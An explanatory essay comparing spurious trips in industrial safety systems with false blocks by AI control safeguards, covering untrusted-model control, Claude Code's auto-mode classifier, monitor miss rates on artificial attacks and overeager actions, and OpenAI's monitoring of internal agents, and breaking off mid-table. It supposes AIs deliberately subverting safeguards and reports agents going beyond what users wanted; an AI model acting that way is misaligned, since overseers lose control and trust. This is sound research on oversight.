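# Setting a minimum usefulness for controlled AI: what spurious-trip and availability limits in industrial safety systems can teach

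## Background: two ways a safeguard can fail, in a plant and around an AI

A minimum usefulness requirement states how much work an AI system must still get done after its operator adds safeguards. Such a requirement is worth writing because safeguards can fail in two ways, by letting some harmful actions through and by stopping some harmless work. Researchers score AI safeguards on both, calling the measures safety and usefulness. These scores don't determine how far usefulness may fall before the system is no longer worth running.

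Process engineers, who design refineries, chemical works and pipelines, have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. A plant's automatic protection may fail to act in an emergency, or it may shut the plant down unnecessarily. Engineers name and measure these two errors separately.

### A high-pressure trip

Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, uses the example of a pipeline in which one stretch can hold 139 bar and the next only 48 bar. (A bar is roughly the pressure of the atmosphere at sea level.) If the full upstream pressure reached the weaker stretch, the pipe could burst. Three transmitters send pressure readings to a logic solver, usually a small dedicated computer. When at least two of the three readings reach 48 bar, the logic solver orders two shutdown valves to close. The valves sit one behind the other, so either can stop the flow alone.

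Sensors, logic and valves together make up a safety instrumented system (SIS), which brings a plant to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises. The protective action in this example, closing the line at 48 bar, is a safety instrumented function (SIF). One SIS can carry out many SIFs. Engineers call the automatic shutdown a trip.

A demand is a real dangerous condition that requires the function to act. In this plant, a demand would arise if the ordinary control equipment failed and the pressure rose to 48 bar. According to Vatn's lecture notes on reliability, *TPK4120* (2022), an SIS has two main jobs: to act when a demand occurs, and not to act when there is none.

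A dangerous failure is a fault that stops the function from acting on a demand. This happens if two valves stick open or two transmitters read too low. One stuck valve is not enough, since the other can still close the line. A spurious trip is the opposite error, in which the function acts without a demand. This happens if two transmitters drift too high or a single valve closes by itself.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, divide this second error by how far its effects spread. If one transmitter wrongly reads 50 bar, they call that a spurious operation. In Ye's pipeline it has no further effect, because the logic solver requires a matching reading from a second transmitter. If a second transmitter gives that reading, the function acts and the event becomes a spurious trip. If closing the line then stops part or all of the process, it is a spurious shutdown.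 They also point out that a spurious trip can happen without broken equipment. A flame detector may falsely detect a fire in reflected sunlight, or correctly detect a welder's flame.

The standard for these systems in the process industries is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. India adopted its first edition unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003). The text defines a "safe failure" as one that cannot leave the system in a hazardous state or unable to function, and gives "nuisance failure" and "spurious trip failure" as other names for it. The word "safe" is slightly misleading. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) object in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* that such failures can reduce production, force the plant to burn off gas, and require a start-up, which has its own hazards.

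People also discover the two errors differently. Hauge and colleagues note that people usually notice a safe failure at once, while a dangerous one stays hidden until someone tests the equipment or a real demand occurs. A plant manager can therefore count last year's spurious trips from the log but has to calculate the chance of a dangerous failure.

### Probability of failure on demand

That calculation produces the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that the function fails when the plant needs it. Operators test the function at regular intervals to uncover hidden faults. Just after a thorough test the chance of a hidden fault is close to zero, and it climbs until the next test. The PFD is the average over the interval. Vatn derives it for a single component:

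$$\mathrm{PFD} = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau}\mathrm{PFD}(t)\,dt \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

Here τ is the time between tests and λ is the rate of dangerous failures that only a test or a demand would reveal. The approximation holds when λτ is small. Suppose a valve sticks open once in 200 years on average and the operator tests it every year. Then λτ is 0.005 and the PFD is 0.0025, or one chance in 400.

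The name "probability of failure on demand" (PFD) is slightly misleading, as Vatn points out. PFD is the probability that the function is out of order at a given moment, whether or not a demand comes then. It equals the chance of failing on a demand only if demands arrive independently of the equipment's state. Even in a plant, that assumption can fail. IEC 61511 warns that where the control system and the protection system use similar components, one cause may create the demand and disable the protection at the same time.

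Standards sort the required PFD into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The ranges below apply to functions that rarely face a demand. The last column is the reciprocal of the PFD, the factor by which the function reduces the frequency of the accident it guards against.

| Level | PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
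| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A function with a PFD of 0.0025 falls in SIL 2. SIL 4 is rare in process plants. Under IEC 61511, designers should avoid it where they reasonably can, by changing the process or adding other layers of protection, because such performance is hard to achieve and harder to maintain over a plant's life. For functions with more than about one demand a year, the standard normally uses a second scale, based on dangerous failures per hour.

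These figures are uncertain. The 61508 Association's *Reliability and Availability* (2024), guidance from an industry body for functional safety, warns that failure rates for similar components often vary by up to a factor of three either side of the norm. With that variation, the PFD of the valve above could be anywhere from about 0.0008, which is SIL 3, to 0.0075, near the weak end of SIL 2. Hauge and colleagues advise reading the results as a basis for comparing designs rather than as true values. Each SIL band spans a factor of ten, which suits data this imprecise fairly well.

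### Two meanings of availability

Engineers often invert such figures and quote availability, the share of time for which something works. The term has caused much confusion because, according to the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems*, one number cannot describe both kinds of failure. Its example is a valve that fails once every ten years. If 90% of the failures are dangerous, then in a century the valve sticks open nine times and closes unnecessarily once. If 90% are safe, those numbers are reversed, but the overall failure rate is the same.

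Safety availability is 1 minus the PFD, or the share of time for which the protection would work if a demand came. The 61508 Association likewise describes average PFD as the time-averaged likelihood of being in a failed state. Production availability is the share of time that the plant is producing, or the share of planned output that it produces.

Spurious trips reduce production availability. Suppose the pressure function trips for nothing once every five years, and the operators need 72 hours to find the cause and restart. Five years contain 43,800 hours, so the loss is

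$$\frac{72}{43{,}800} \approx 0.0016 = 0.16\%$$

of production time, or a little over 14 hours in an average year. If nothing else ever stopped the plant, its production availability would be 99.84%.

Suppose now that the same function has the PFD of 0.0025 worked out above, so its safety availability is 99.75%. This percentage is unrelated to the earlier one. The 0.16% missing from the earlier figure is time when the line is shut and everybody knows it, while the 0.25% missing here is time, about 22 hours in an average year, when the pipeline runs without this protection and nobody knows it. In most years that has no consequences. With one real demand every ten years, and demands that arrive independently of the equipment's condition, the function would fail to meet a demand about once in 4,000 years, perhaps resulting in a burst pipe.

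They also have different remedies. If a restart took 144 hours instead of 72, production availability would drop to 99.67% but the PFD would not change. Testing the valve twice a year would halve its PFD without reducing production, provided the tests did not interrupt the flow.

High percentages can hide large differences too. A function with a safety availability of 99% fails on one demand in 100, while one with 99.99% fails on one in 10,000, although the two figures differ by less than one percentage point. A similar gap in production availability would be worth about 87 hours of output a year, and an accountant can look up the value of that output. A designer therefore can't use a target such as "99% available" without knowing which availability is meant and the consequences of losing it for an hour.

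### The same two errors around an AI

AI control refers to safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the AI is trying to cause it. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* sets the standard that a developer's safety measures should prevent unacceptable outcomes even when the AI deliberately tries to subvert them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's general safety approach, treats control as a second line of defense. The developer first tries to train a model that does not pursue harmful aims. In case that fails, the developer also restricts what the model can reach and watches what it does, as a security team would with an employee who might be working for someone else.

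In practice, the second line is needed because developers already rely heavily on models whose aims they cannot verify. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international report on AI safety research priorities, developers use their internal models throughout their organisations, including to build new models and to automate safety evaluation and oversight.

Research on AI control distinguishes untrusted models, which are capable and might misbehave deliberately, from trusted models, which are weaker and which the developer judges unlikely to do so. This trust is a matter of degree. Singapore AISI writes of "relatively trusted weaker systems", and says nobody has verified the alignment of the overseeing AI systems (whether their aims match those of their developers), which it lists as a core research gap.

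A safeguard around an untrusted model can make the same two errors as a pressure trip. A miss, where the safeguard lets a harmful action through, corresponds to a dangerous failure. A false block, where it stops, delays or hands over harmless work, corresponds to a spurious trip. But a spurious trip usually closes a whole line for hours or days, whereas a false block may affect only one task or waste a few minutes. Most false blocks will also resemble the sunlight that looked like fire more than the transmitter that drifted, because the safeguard isn't broken but has misclassified harmless work.

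The safety score measures how well the safeguards prevent harm. Developers stage attempts at harm to measure this because they cannot wait for real ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes control evaluations in which a test team deliberately prepares models to attempt a particular harm in an imitation of the real workplace. The results can support a control safety case, a structured argument that the model cannot get round the safeguards to cause an unacceptable outcome. The usefulness score measures how well the work gets done with the safeguards in place, usually as an average task success rate. It corresponds to production availability in a plant.

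Handing work to a weaker trusted model increases safety but reduces usefulness. This loss is one example of the overhead of oversight, which *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) discusses under the name "control tax".

One set of safeguards may score better than another on both safety and usefulness, or each may score better on one. The Pareto frontier is the set of options for which one measure can rise only if the other falls, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) uses the term for this trade between safety and usefulness. Suppose safeguards A stop 90 of 100 harmful attempts and let the AI complete 80 of 100 tasks, safeguards B stop 97 attempts and allow 65 tasks, and safeguards C stop 88 attempts and allow 70 tasks. Nobody should choose C, because A is better on both scores. A and B are both on the frontier, and the frontier doesn't determine which of them is better.

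Plant designs can be sorted in the same way. Replacing the three transmitters in Ye's pipeline with one makes both errors more likely at ordinary failure rates, so the single transmitter is off the frontier (ignoring the price of the two extra instruments). Choosing between one valve and two involves a trade-off. With two in the line, either can protect the pipe, but either can also shut it unnecessarily. Lundteigen and Rausand conclude that, in general, adding parallel protection of this kind makes a system safer but more prone to spurious activation. To choose, an engineer needs limits set independently of the trade-off: a minimum SIL and a maximum spurious trip rate, which IEC 61511 also calls for.

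AI developers have nothing comparable. Singapore AISI reports that current methods cannot give strong quantitative assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems, like those that exist for jet engines and nuclear reactors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that control techniques are in use on running AI agents, but that no one has demonstrated a control safety case. Adopting the safety half of process-industry practice would therefore require a precision that AI developers cannot yet supply.

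A deeper objection to borrowing from industrial safety is that plant equipment is never an adversary, while a controlled AI might be. Shah and colleagues separate mistakes, where an AI does harm without knowing it, from misalignment, where it does harm knowingly. They expect standard safety engineering to work well against mistakes because there is no adversary, but control is meant for cases where there is one.

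The comparison with plants looks more promising for usefulness than for safety. A false block stops harmless work, so at first sight it should be possible to count the lost hours as plants do, whether or not the AI would misbehave at other times. Can the way plants limit spurious trips show how much usefulness a controlled AI must keep?

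## Defining and measuring the usefulness that safeguards cost

An operator has to define a loss before it can limit it. A refinery that shuts down unnecessarily loses barrels of product. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, loses time for experiments. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes reliability studies of the accelerator that distinguish the same two errors process engineers do, and notes that unnecessary protective actions mainly reduce availability and scientific efficiency. An AI system that writes software or does research loses completed tasks.

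Developers, however, usually count a safeguard's errors in much smaller units, such as a single command the AI tried to run. Converting those errors into lost tasks takes several steps, and depending on the choices made, the estimated loss can range from almost nothing to a third of the benefit of using the AI.

### From a false flag to a halted task

The three levels of spurious activation (spurious operation, spurious trip and spurious shutdown) apply fairly directly to AI. They also appear in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (2008).

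| In a plant | Around an AI | Typical cost for the AI's user |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious operation: one transmitter reads too high | One monitor flags a harmless action | A second check, or some of a person's attention |
| Spurious trip: the function closes the line | A false block: the safeguards stop, delay or hand over harmless work | A retry, a wait or a weaker result |
| Spurious shutdown: the process stops | The whole task halts | The task, or the time until somebody restarts it |

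All three can occur in Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which its model, Claude, writes and runs software for a user. In the tool's auto mode, a classifier (here a second AI model) determines whether an action may go ahead without the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a quick first check flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check clears most of those, leaving 0.4% of all harmless actions blocked. Out of every 10,000 harmless actions, 850 are falsely flagged and 40 are falsely blocked. The other 810 flags use some extra computing and cause a short delay.

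Halted tasks are even rarer. After a block, Claude normally tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it stops and a person has to step in. If the tool is running unattended, the session ends.

Even an error at the lowest level takes up staff time if a person has to review it. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) describes a gas-fired boiler with three water-level measurements, where a disagreement between them alerts the operator but doesn't stop the boiler. One operator can deal with an occasional alert. But if an AI developer's systems take a million harmless actions a day, a check that wrongly flags 8.5% of them would produce 85,000 flags. At one minute each, people would need more than 1,400 hours a day to review them all.

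False blocks also differ in their causes, like the two false demands on the flame detector. A better detector would no longer respond to sunlight, but it would still respond to a welder's flame unless it received information that the welding was authorised.

A classifier makes the sunlight mistake when it takes a harmless command for a destructive one, and the welder mistake when it correctly recognises that a command will delete files but not that the user asked for the deletion. During development, Anthropic tested a version of the classifier that judged actions without seeing the user's requests. It had the lowest miss rate of the versions tested, but it made welder mistakes, blocking things that users had plainly asked for. More capable monitors should make fewer sunlight mistakes, but they will still make welder mistakes if they have no information about what the user has permitted.

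The match with plants is looser for consequences. Lundteigen and Rausand list lost production, stress on the equipment, and hazards while the operators restore the system. Lost production has an obvious AI equivalent, and equipment stress has hardly any. Restoration hazards may have one. An AI stopped halfway through reorganising a database could leave it in a worse state than if the AI had never started or had been allowed to finish, and counting completed tasks would not capture that damage.

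Complete outages also happen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model after it misbehaved. After restoring limited access, the company tuned the new safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### A refinery that slows down instead of stopping

The analogy is weakest for false blocks, because a trusted model that takes over the work often still does it, though perhaps less well.

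Ed Marszal, president of the process safety consultancy Kenexis, describes a closer equivalent than the pipeline trip, this one from refineries, in the company's podcast on IEC 61511. A sulfur recovery unit disposes of hydrogen sulfide, a waste gas, by burning it and passing the products over a catalyst to make sulfur. The unit makes little money, but a refinery cannot run without disposing of its waste, and an old unit often limits how much oil the whole site can process. To get more through the same vessel, operators add pure oxygen to the air that feeds the flame.

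Too much oxygen can set the catalyst on fire, so a safety instrumented function monitors the temperature and closes the reactor's inlets if the temperature rises too far. Suppose the temperature measurement fails and the system detects the fault. The operators could trip the unit, which might force the whole refinery to cut back or shut down. They could also keep running until the instrument is repaired, but then a fire might destroy the catalyst and stop the refinery for much longer. As a compromise, Marszal suggests shutting off the pure oxygen and continuing to run on air, with slightly lower throughput.

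Suppose the repair takes 72 hours and running on air reduces output by a tenth. The refinery then loses the equivalent of 7.2 hours of full production. It would lose all 72 hours if a trip stopped the whole site for the same period.

Pure oxygen resembles an untrusted model, and air the trusted model, because oxygen brings both more output and more danger. The comparison is inexact, since the refinery's operators cut the oxygen because they know a protective instrument has failed, whereas an AI safeguard usually hands over work because an action looks suspicious. Sending everything to the trusted model while a monitor is out of order would be a closer match. The refinery also returns to oxygen after the repair, while a task handed to the trusted model normally stays there.

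The refinery's way of measuring the loss does carry over to AI. A refinery's loss is the size of the reduction multiplied by how long it lasts, and an AI's is the difference in usefulness between the two models multiplied by the share of tasks that moves from one to the other.

### Calculating usefulness from needless handovers

Suppose the untrusted model completes 80% of tasks and the trusted fallback completes 50%. If the safeguards needlessly hand over a share *f* of the tasks, the average success rate is

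$$U = (1-f)\times 0.80 + f\times 0.50 = 0.80 - 0.30f$$

With *f* at 10%, usefulness is 77%. Without a fallback, every blocked task would fail, just as a tripped plant produces nothing, and usefulness would be 72% (0.80 × 0.90).

There are at least two other ways to report the 77%. It is 96% of what the untrusted model achieves without safeguards. It is also 90% of the possible gain over the fallback:

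$$\frac{0.77-0.50}{0.80-0.50} = 0.90$$

The 96% figure overstates how much of the untrusted model's usefulness remains under the safeguards. If the safeguards handed every task to the fallback model, the system would still keep 62.5% of the unguarded success rate, although the untrusted model would contribute nothing. The share of the gain would fall to zero, so it is the better measure of whether the untrusted model is worth running. However, it makes small losses look large when the two models have similar success rates. If the fallback completed 78% of tasks, a system could lose half the gain and complete only one percentage point fewer tasks. An operator would do well to report both the success rate and the share of the gain.

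The formula assumes that the tasks handed over are typical, which they may not be. Suppose the safeguards mostly hand over difficult tasks on which the untrusted model still succeeds 80% of the time but the fallback only 20%. Then a 10% handover rate lowers usefulness by 6 points instead of 3, to 74%. If both models would have failed on those tasks, the handovers don't reduce usefulness at all. Measuring the actual loss requires running both models on a sample of the handed-over tasks.

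The definition of success matters just as much. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 ambiguous requests, such as clearing out old files or restarting a faulty service, and counted only safe completions as successes. The success rate was 29.7% with no permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode on. This safeguard blocked some legitimate work, but the score still rose because it also prevented some harmful completions.

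That score is sensible for a user deciding whether to switch auto mode on, but it doesn't suit a minimum usefulness requirement because it already includes safety. An operator who set a safety limit and then a minimum for this score would count the benefit of safety twice, and a safeguard that blocked a lot of legitimate work could pass. It is better to measure usefulness on harmless tasks, where every block is a false positive.

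*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also keeps safety out of its overall score, because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still score well.

Their second complaint about averages applies directly to usefulness. An agent that always fails on the same tasks can have the same mean success rate as one that fails at random. For a task with success probability *p*, they score consistency as (2*p* − 1)² and average over tasks. An agent that always completes the same 77 tasks out of 100 and never the other 23 scores 1, while an agent with a 77% chance on every task scores 0.29. People can work around the consistent agent's failures by doing those 23 tasks themselves.

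An average can also obscure false blocks that are concentrated in one kind of work. Suppose the 10% of tasks handed over are exactly the database tasks. The database team's success rate then falls from 80% to 50%, other teams see no change, and the organisation still reports 77%. A minimum set only for the average would allow this.

### Costs that fall on every task

Safeguards reduce usefulness even when they don't intervene, because checking the actions they allow takes time and computing. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the feature, warned that it might have a small effect on cost, delay and token use (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, and providers often charge by them). In August 2026 the company stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier's tokens, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).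 The company now bears that cost instead of those subscribers.

The nearest plant equivalent is a test that interrupts production, which costs the same whether or not the test finds a fault. But plants test their valves perhaps once or twice a year, and an AI safeguard may check thousands of actions a day, so small costs add up. Take a task of 100 actions that lasts an hour, and let each check add 1.2 seconds. The task now takes 62 minutes. A system with a success rate of 77% then completes

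$$\frac{0.77}{62/60} \approx 0.745$$

tasks per hour, compared with 0.80 for the unguarded model. The delay has cost about 2.5 tasks per 100 hours, nearly as much as the 3 lost by needlessly handing over a tenth of the work.

Whether a delay matters depends on who is waiting. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m., and in the morning he found three proposed code changes. Fifteen more minutes would have made no difference to him. For a programmer watching the screen, the same delay might be the most annoying part of the system. Tasks completed and tasks completed per hour are both reasonable measures of usefulness, but an operator has to pick one before setting a minimum.

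Human review is often the larger expense. If an organisation runs 1,000 tasks a day, the safeguards flag 10% of them, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each, review takes 500 minutes, slightly more than one person's working day. The success rate doesn't count this time. A developer could raise the success rate by sending more flagged tasks to people instead of to the weaker model, even if the extra review made the whole system less worthwhile.

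The measured loss of usefulness also depends on the starting point. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, which asked the user for approval far more often. Anthropic adds that, among business customers who have adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more proposed code changes, though some of that difference may arise because busy programmers are more likely to choose auto mode. Both figures are gains because they compare auto mode with a more intrusive safeguard, which also caught fewer dangerous commands in Anthropic's tests. Auto mode would probably show a loss if compared with an AI that nobody checks. Plants seldom face this ambiguity because they can compare actual output with planned output.

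### Errors per action and errors per task

Anthropic's figure of 0.4% sounds negligible, but it applies to single actions. If a task consists of *n* harmless actions, and each has an independent chance *p* of a false block, the chance of at least one false block in the task is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.004 and *n* = 100, this comes to 33%. For a task of 10 actions it is 4%, and for one of 1,000 actions it is 98%. As AI systems take on longer tasks, a safeguard whose error rate stays the same will interrupt a growing share of those tasks.

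The loss of usefulness also depends on what happens after a false block. If a single false block sends the whole task to the fallback, *f* is 33%, and the usefulness formula gives 0.80 − 0.30 × 0.33, or about 70%. An error rate of 0.4% then removes a third of the gain from using the untrusted model. But Anthropic reports that a false block in auto mode usually leads to one retry. On that basis, a task of 100 actions needs an average of 0.4 extra actions, and its chance of success should hardly change.

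False blocks are probably not independent, because after a block Claude looks for another route to the same goal, and the classifier may block that route for the same reason. Suppose the first attempt at any step has a 0.4% chance of a false block. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would occur in only about one in 160,000 tasks of 100 actions and would almost never halt a session. If each retry after a block instead had a 50% chance of another false block, about one task in ten would reach three in a row.

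Clustering can also reduce the number of tasks that false blocks affect. One hundred tasks of 100 actions contain 10,000 actions, of which about 40 would be falsely blocked. If those blocks were independent, they would affect about 33 tasks, but if they came in groups of four, they would affect only ten. Someone who knows only the rate per action therefore can't tell how many tasks are affected, or how badly. The direct remedy is to count affected tasks as well as blocked actions.

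Engineers can quote spurious trips per year for a plant because transmitters drift and valves fail as time passes. False blocks of an AI depend on how much work it does. An idle AI causes none, and one that does ten times as much work as another causes roughly ten times as many. A limit of five false blocks a year would therefore be far too strict for a busy system and meaningless for an idle one.

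### What the published figures measure

The best-documented rates concern auto mode, and they come from very different samples.

| Source and sample | False blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | 0.4% | not measured |
| Anthropic: 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | not applicable | 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | not applicable | 5.7% |
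| Ji and colleagues: 253 actions in response to ambiguous requests | 19.8% (22 of 111) | 81.0% (115 of 142) |
| Ji and colleagues: the 160 of those actions that the classifier examined | 31.9% (22 of 69) | 70.3% (64 of 91) |

Anthropic's false-block rate is known much more precisely than its miss rate on real actions. The false-block rate comes from about 40 errors in 10,000, so the true rate for this kind of work is about 0.3% to 0.5%, allowing only for sampling error. The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. This second sample is small because real dangerous actions are uncommon, and someone has to notice one before it can go into a test.

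Anthropic calls those 52 actions "overeager", meaning that the AI was trying to help and went too far. The miss rate is therefore for overeager actions, not deliberate sabotage, which makes it weaker evidence for control. This matters much less for the false-block rate, because blocking an honest action is a nuisance whether the classifier is meant to catch overeagerness or sabotage.

Anthropic accepted more misses to get so few false blocks and make a tool that people could leave running. The quick first check alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, compared with 17% for both checks together. But if every flag from that first check had blocked an action, its 8.5% false-flag rate would have interrupted nearly every task of 100 actions.

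Ji and colleagues found a false-block rate about 50 times Anthropic's 0.4%. They don't regard this as a contradiction. Their requests deliberately put things the AI had permission to change next to similar things it did not, whereas most of an employee's ordinary actions are presumably easy to judge. Even within their test, the rate ranged from 9.2% when the request concerned something low-risk, such as a test system, to 34.8% when it concerned something high-risk, such as a system in live use. A false-block rate therefore depends on the workload as well as the safeguard. An operator who applies Anthropic's 0.4% to a workplace with more consequential work could badly misjudge usefulness.

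Their two rows in the table also show how much the false-block rate depends on the denominator. The same 22 false blocks are 19.8% of all harmless actions and 31.9% of the harmless actions the classifier examined. The lower figure is the right measure of lost work, because the user also benefits from the actions that pass without a check. The higher figure is more useful for improving the classifier.

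Anthropic later reported that auto mode's miss rate on artificial attacks run by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. The announcement does not include a matching false-block rate. The stronger classifier may have reduced both errors, or it may have caught more attacks by blocking more legitimate work, which would only be a move along the Pareto frontier.

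One customer, the software company Gusto, has counted sessions instead of actions. Vorwerck reports that a team there found at least one block in roughly 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026. She presents this as evidence that the classifier has a real effect without slowing down legitimate tasks. The figure can't establish that, because it combines correct blocks with false ones, but it does mean that false blocks affected at most about a tenth of the team's sessions. This per-session figure is closer to what a usefulness requirement needs than any of the per-action rates. Reviewing the blocked sessions would turn it into an estimate of *f*, provided the reviewers also noted which blocks caused more disruption than a retry.

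OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents creates a different kind of burden. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 sessions, or about seven a day. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system.

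This isn't a false-block rate, because the monitor reviewed sessions after they had ended and OpenAI did not state how many alerts were mistaken. An alert took up an investigator's time but did not interrupt the agent. The staff tests are a little like the welder's flame, in that the monitor may have classified the activity correctly even though no real agent had gone astray. Seven alerts a day must have reduced usefulness only slightly for a company of OpenAI's size. A monitor that had to approve each action before it went ahead could reduce usefulness much more, even with the same accuracy.

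A low number of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor misses few cases. According to Tarre, the monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, but this does not show how many unnoticed cases it missed. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real work. It has since expanded its monitoring, and *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways OpenAI evaluates the newer system.

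Counting misses, the harmful actions that a safeguard lets through, is much harder than counting false blocks. At Anthropic's rate, a reviewer looking for false blocks among 10,000 actions only has to check the few dozen that the safeguard stopped. Misjudging one in ten of these would put the count off by about four. A reviewer looking for misses has to check the more than 9,900 actions that went ahead. Wrongly marking 1% of these as harmful would add about 100 to the count, probably far more than the number of real misses.

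## Calculating misses and false alarms from the same design

An operator who counts false blocks but not misses sees only half of the trade-off. Plant engineers face the same problem, and they calculate the rates of both errors from the design. They need to know how often each part misses a hazard, how often it raises a false alarm, and how the system combines the parts' signals. Changing the parts or how the system combines their signals usually affects both error rates.

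### Voting

Engineers call a sensor or valve, together with its connections, a channel. Voting is the rule that combines the signals of several channels. An M-out-of-N (MooN) group has N channels and acts when at least M of them call for action. The three transmitters in Ye's pipeline form a 2oo3 group, and the two valves form a 1oo2 group because either can stop the flow. A single channel is 1oo1, and a pair that must both call for action is 2oo2.

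A group of N channels needs M of them working to act on a demand. M false signals are enough to cause a spurious trip, so avoiding one requires at least N − M + 1 channels to give no false signal. This number usually differs from M. In Ye's example, a group of five sensors acts on signals from any two. Two false signals would trip the plant, so at least four of the five sensors must give no false signal.

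Lundteigen and Rausand show that a MooN group can still trip when needed with N − M channels stuck, and that it takes more than M − 1 false signals to trip it spuriously. These two numbers add up to N − 1, so a pair of channels can tolerate only one fault, which is a stuck channel under 1oo2 voting or a false signal under 2oo2. Three channels with 2oo3 voting can tolerate one of each.

Specialists can get this calculation wrong. Ye found that a technical report from the International Society of Automation (ISA) gives an incorrect spurious trip formula for 2oo4, because the formula doesn't account for the need for three of the four channels to stay quiet to avoid a spurious trip. The oil company Saudi Aramco took its formulas from that report.

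### Missed demands

As before, λ is the rate of hidden dangerous faults, here per channel, and τ is the time between tests. At time *t* after a test, the chance that a given channel has failed is about λ*t*. If channels fail independently and operators test them all at the same time, the results for the four common designs are as follows.

| Voting | The group cannot act if | Chance at time *t* | PFD (average over τ) |
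|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | the channel has failed | λ*t* | λτ/2 |
| 1oo2 | both channels have failed | (λ*t*)² | (λτ)²/3 |
| 2oo2 | either channel has failed | 2λ*t* | λτ |
| 2oo3 | any two channels have failed | 3(λ*t*)² | (λτ)² |

The 2oo3 row has a factor of 3 because three channels can be paired in three ways. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the general version by counting the smallest sets of failures that disable a group.

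Squaring the single-channel PFD gives (λτ)²/4, which is too low for the 1oo2 PFD. Both channels are most likely to be broken late in the test interval, so they tend to be broken at the same time. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using FTA*, warn that most software multiplies the averages in this way. Testing one channel midway between the other's tests, instead of testing both at the same time, lowers the 1oo2 PFD by 38%, according to the lecture notes *Calculation of system reliability metrics*.

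Independence is the doubtful assumption here. A technician may miscalibrate every transmitter on a vessel, or sea spray may foul a whole set of flame detectors. Engineers call these common-cause failures. The simplest way to model them is the beta factor (β), the share of a channel's failures that hit all the channels at once. The remaining failures, 1 − β, are independent. The shared failures act like one extra component with failure rate βλ, which the other channels can't outvote:

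$$\mathrm{PFD}_{1oo2} = \frac{\left((1-\beta)\lambda\tau\right)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

$$\mathrm{PFD}_{2oo3} = \left((1-\beta)\lambda\tau\right)^2 + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

The formulas for 1oo1 and 2oo2 stay as they were, because one stuck channel already disables those groups.

### Spurious trips

If one channel gives false signals at a rate λ<sub>S</sub>, a 1oo1 group trips spuriously at the same rate. A 1oo2 group trips spuriously at 2λ<sub>S</sub>, because either channel can cause the trip.

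In groups that need two signals, timing matters. Ye assumes that a false signal from one channel soon comes to light, so it lasts only until somebody repairs the channel, which takes a time *r*. In a 2oo2 group, a first false signal arrives at the rate 2λ<sub>S</sub>, and the chance that the other channel joins it during the repair is λ<sub>S</sub>*r*. In a 2oo3 group, the first arrives at the rate 3λ<sub>S</sub>, and either of two channels may join it, so the chance is 2λ<sub>S</sub>*r*. Multiplying these, and adding the shared failures, gives the spurious trip rate (STR):

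$$\mathrm{STR}_{2oo2} = 2\left((1-\beta)\lambda_S\right)^2 r + \beta\lambda_S$$

$$\mathrm{STR}_{2oo3} = 6\left((1-\beta)\lambda_S\right)^2 r + \beta\lambda_S$$

### Four designs compared

Suppose each channel develops 2 hidden dangerous faults per million hours, or one in 57 years, and gives 5 false signals per million hours, or one in 23 years. Operators test the channels every year (8,760 hours), a repair takes 8 hours, and β is 10% for both kinds of failure. Then λτ is 0.01752. For 2oo3,

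$$\mathrm{PFD} = (0.9\times 0.01752)^2 + \frac{0.1\times 0.01752}{2} = 0.00025 + 0.00088 \approx 0.0011$$

$$\mathrm{STR} = 6\,(0.9\times 5\times 10^{-6})^2\times 8 + 0.1\times 5\times 10^{-6} \approx 5.01\times 10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}$$

which is 0.0044 trips a year. The same steps give the other rows.

| Voting | PFD | SIL band | Spurious trips per year | Average time between trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
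| 1oo1 | 0.0088 | SIL 2 | 0.044 | 23 years |
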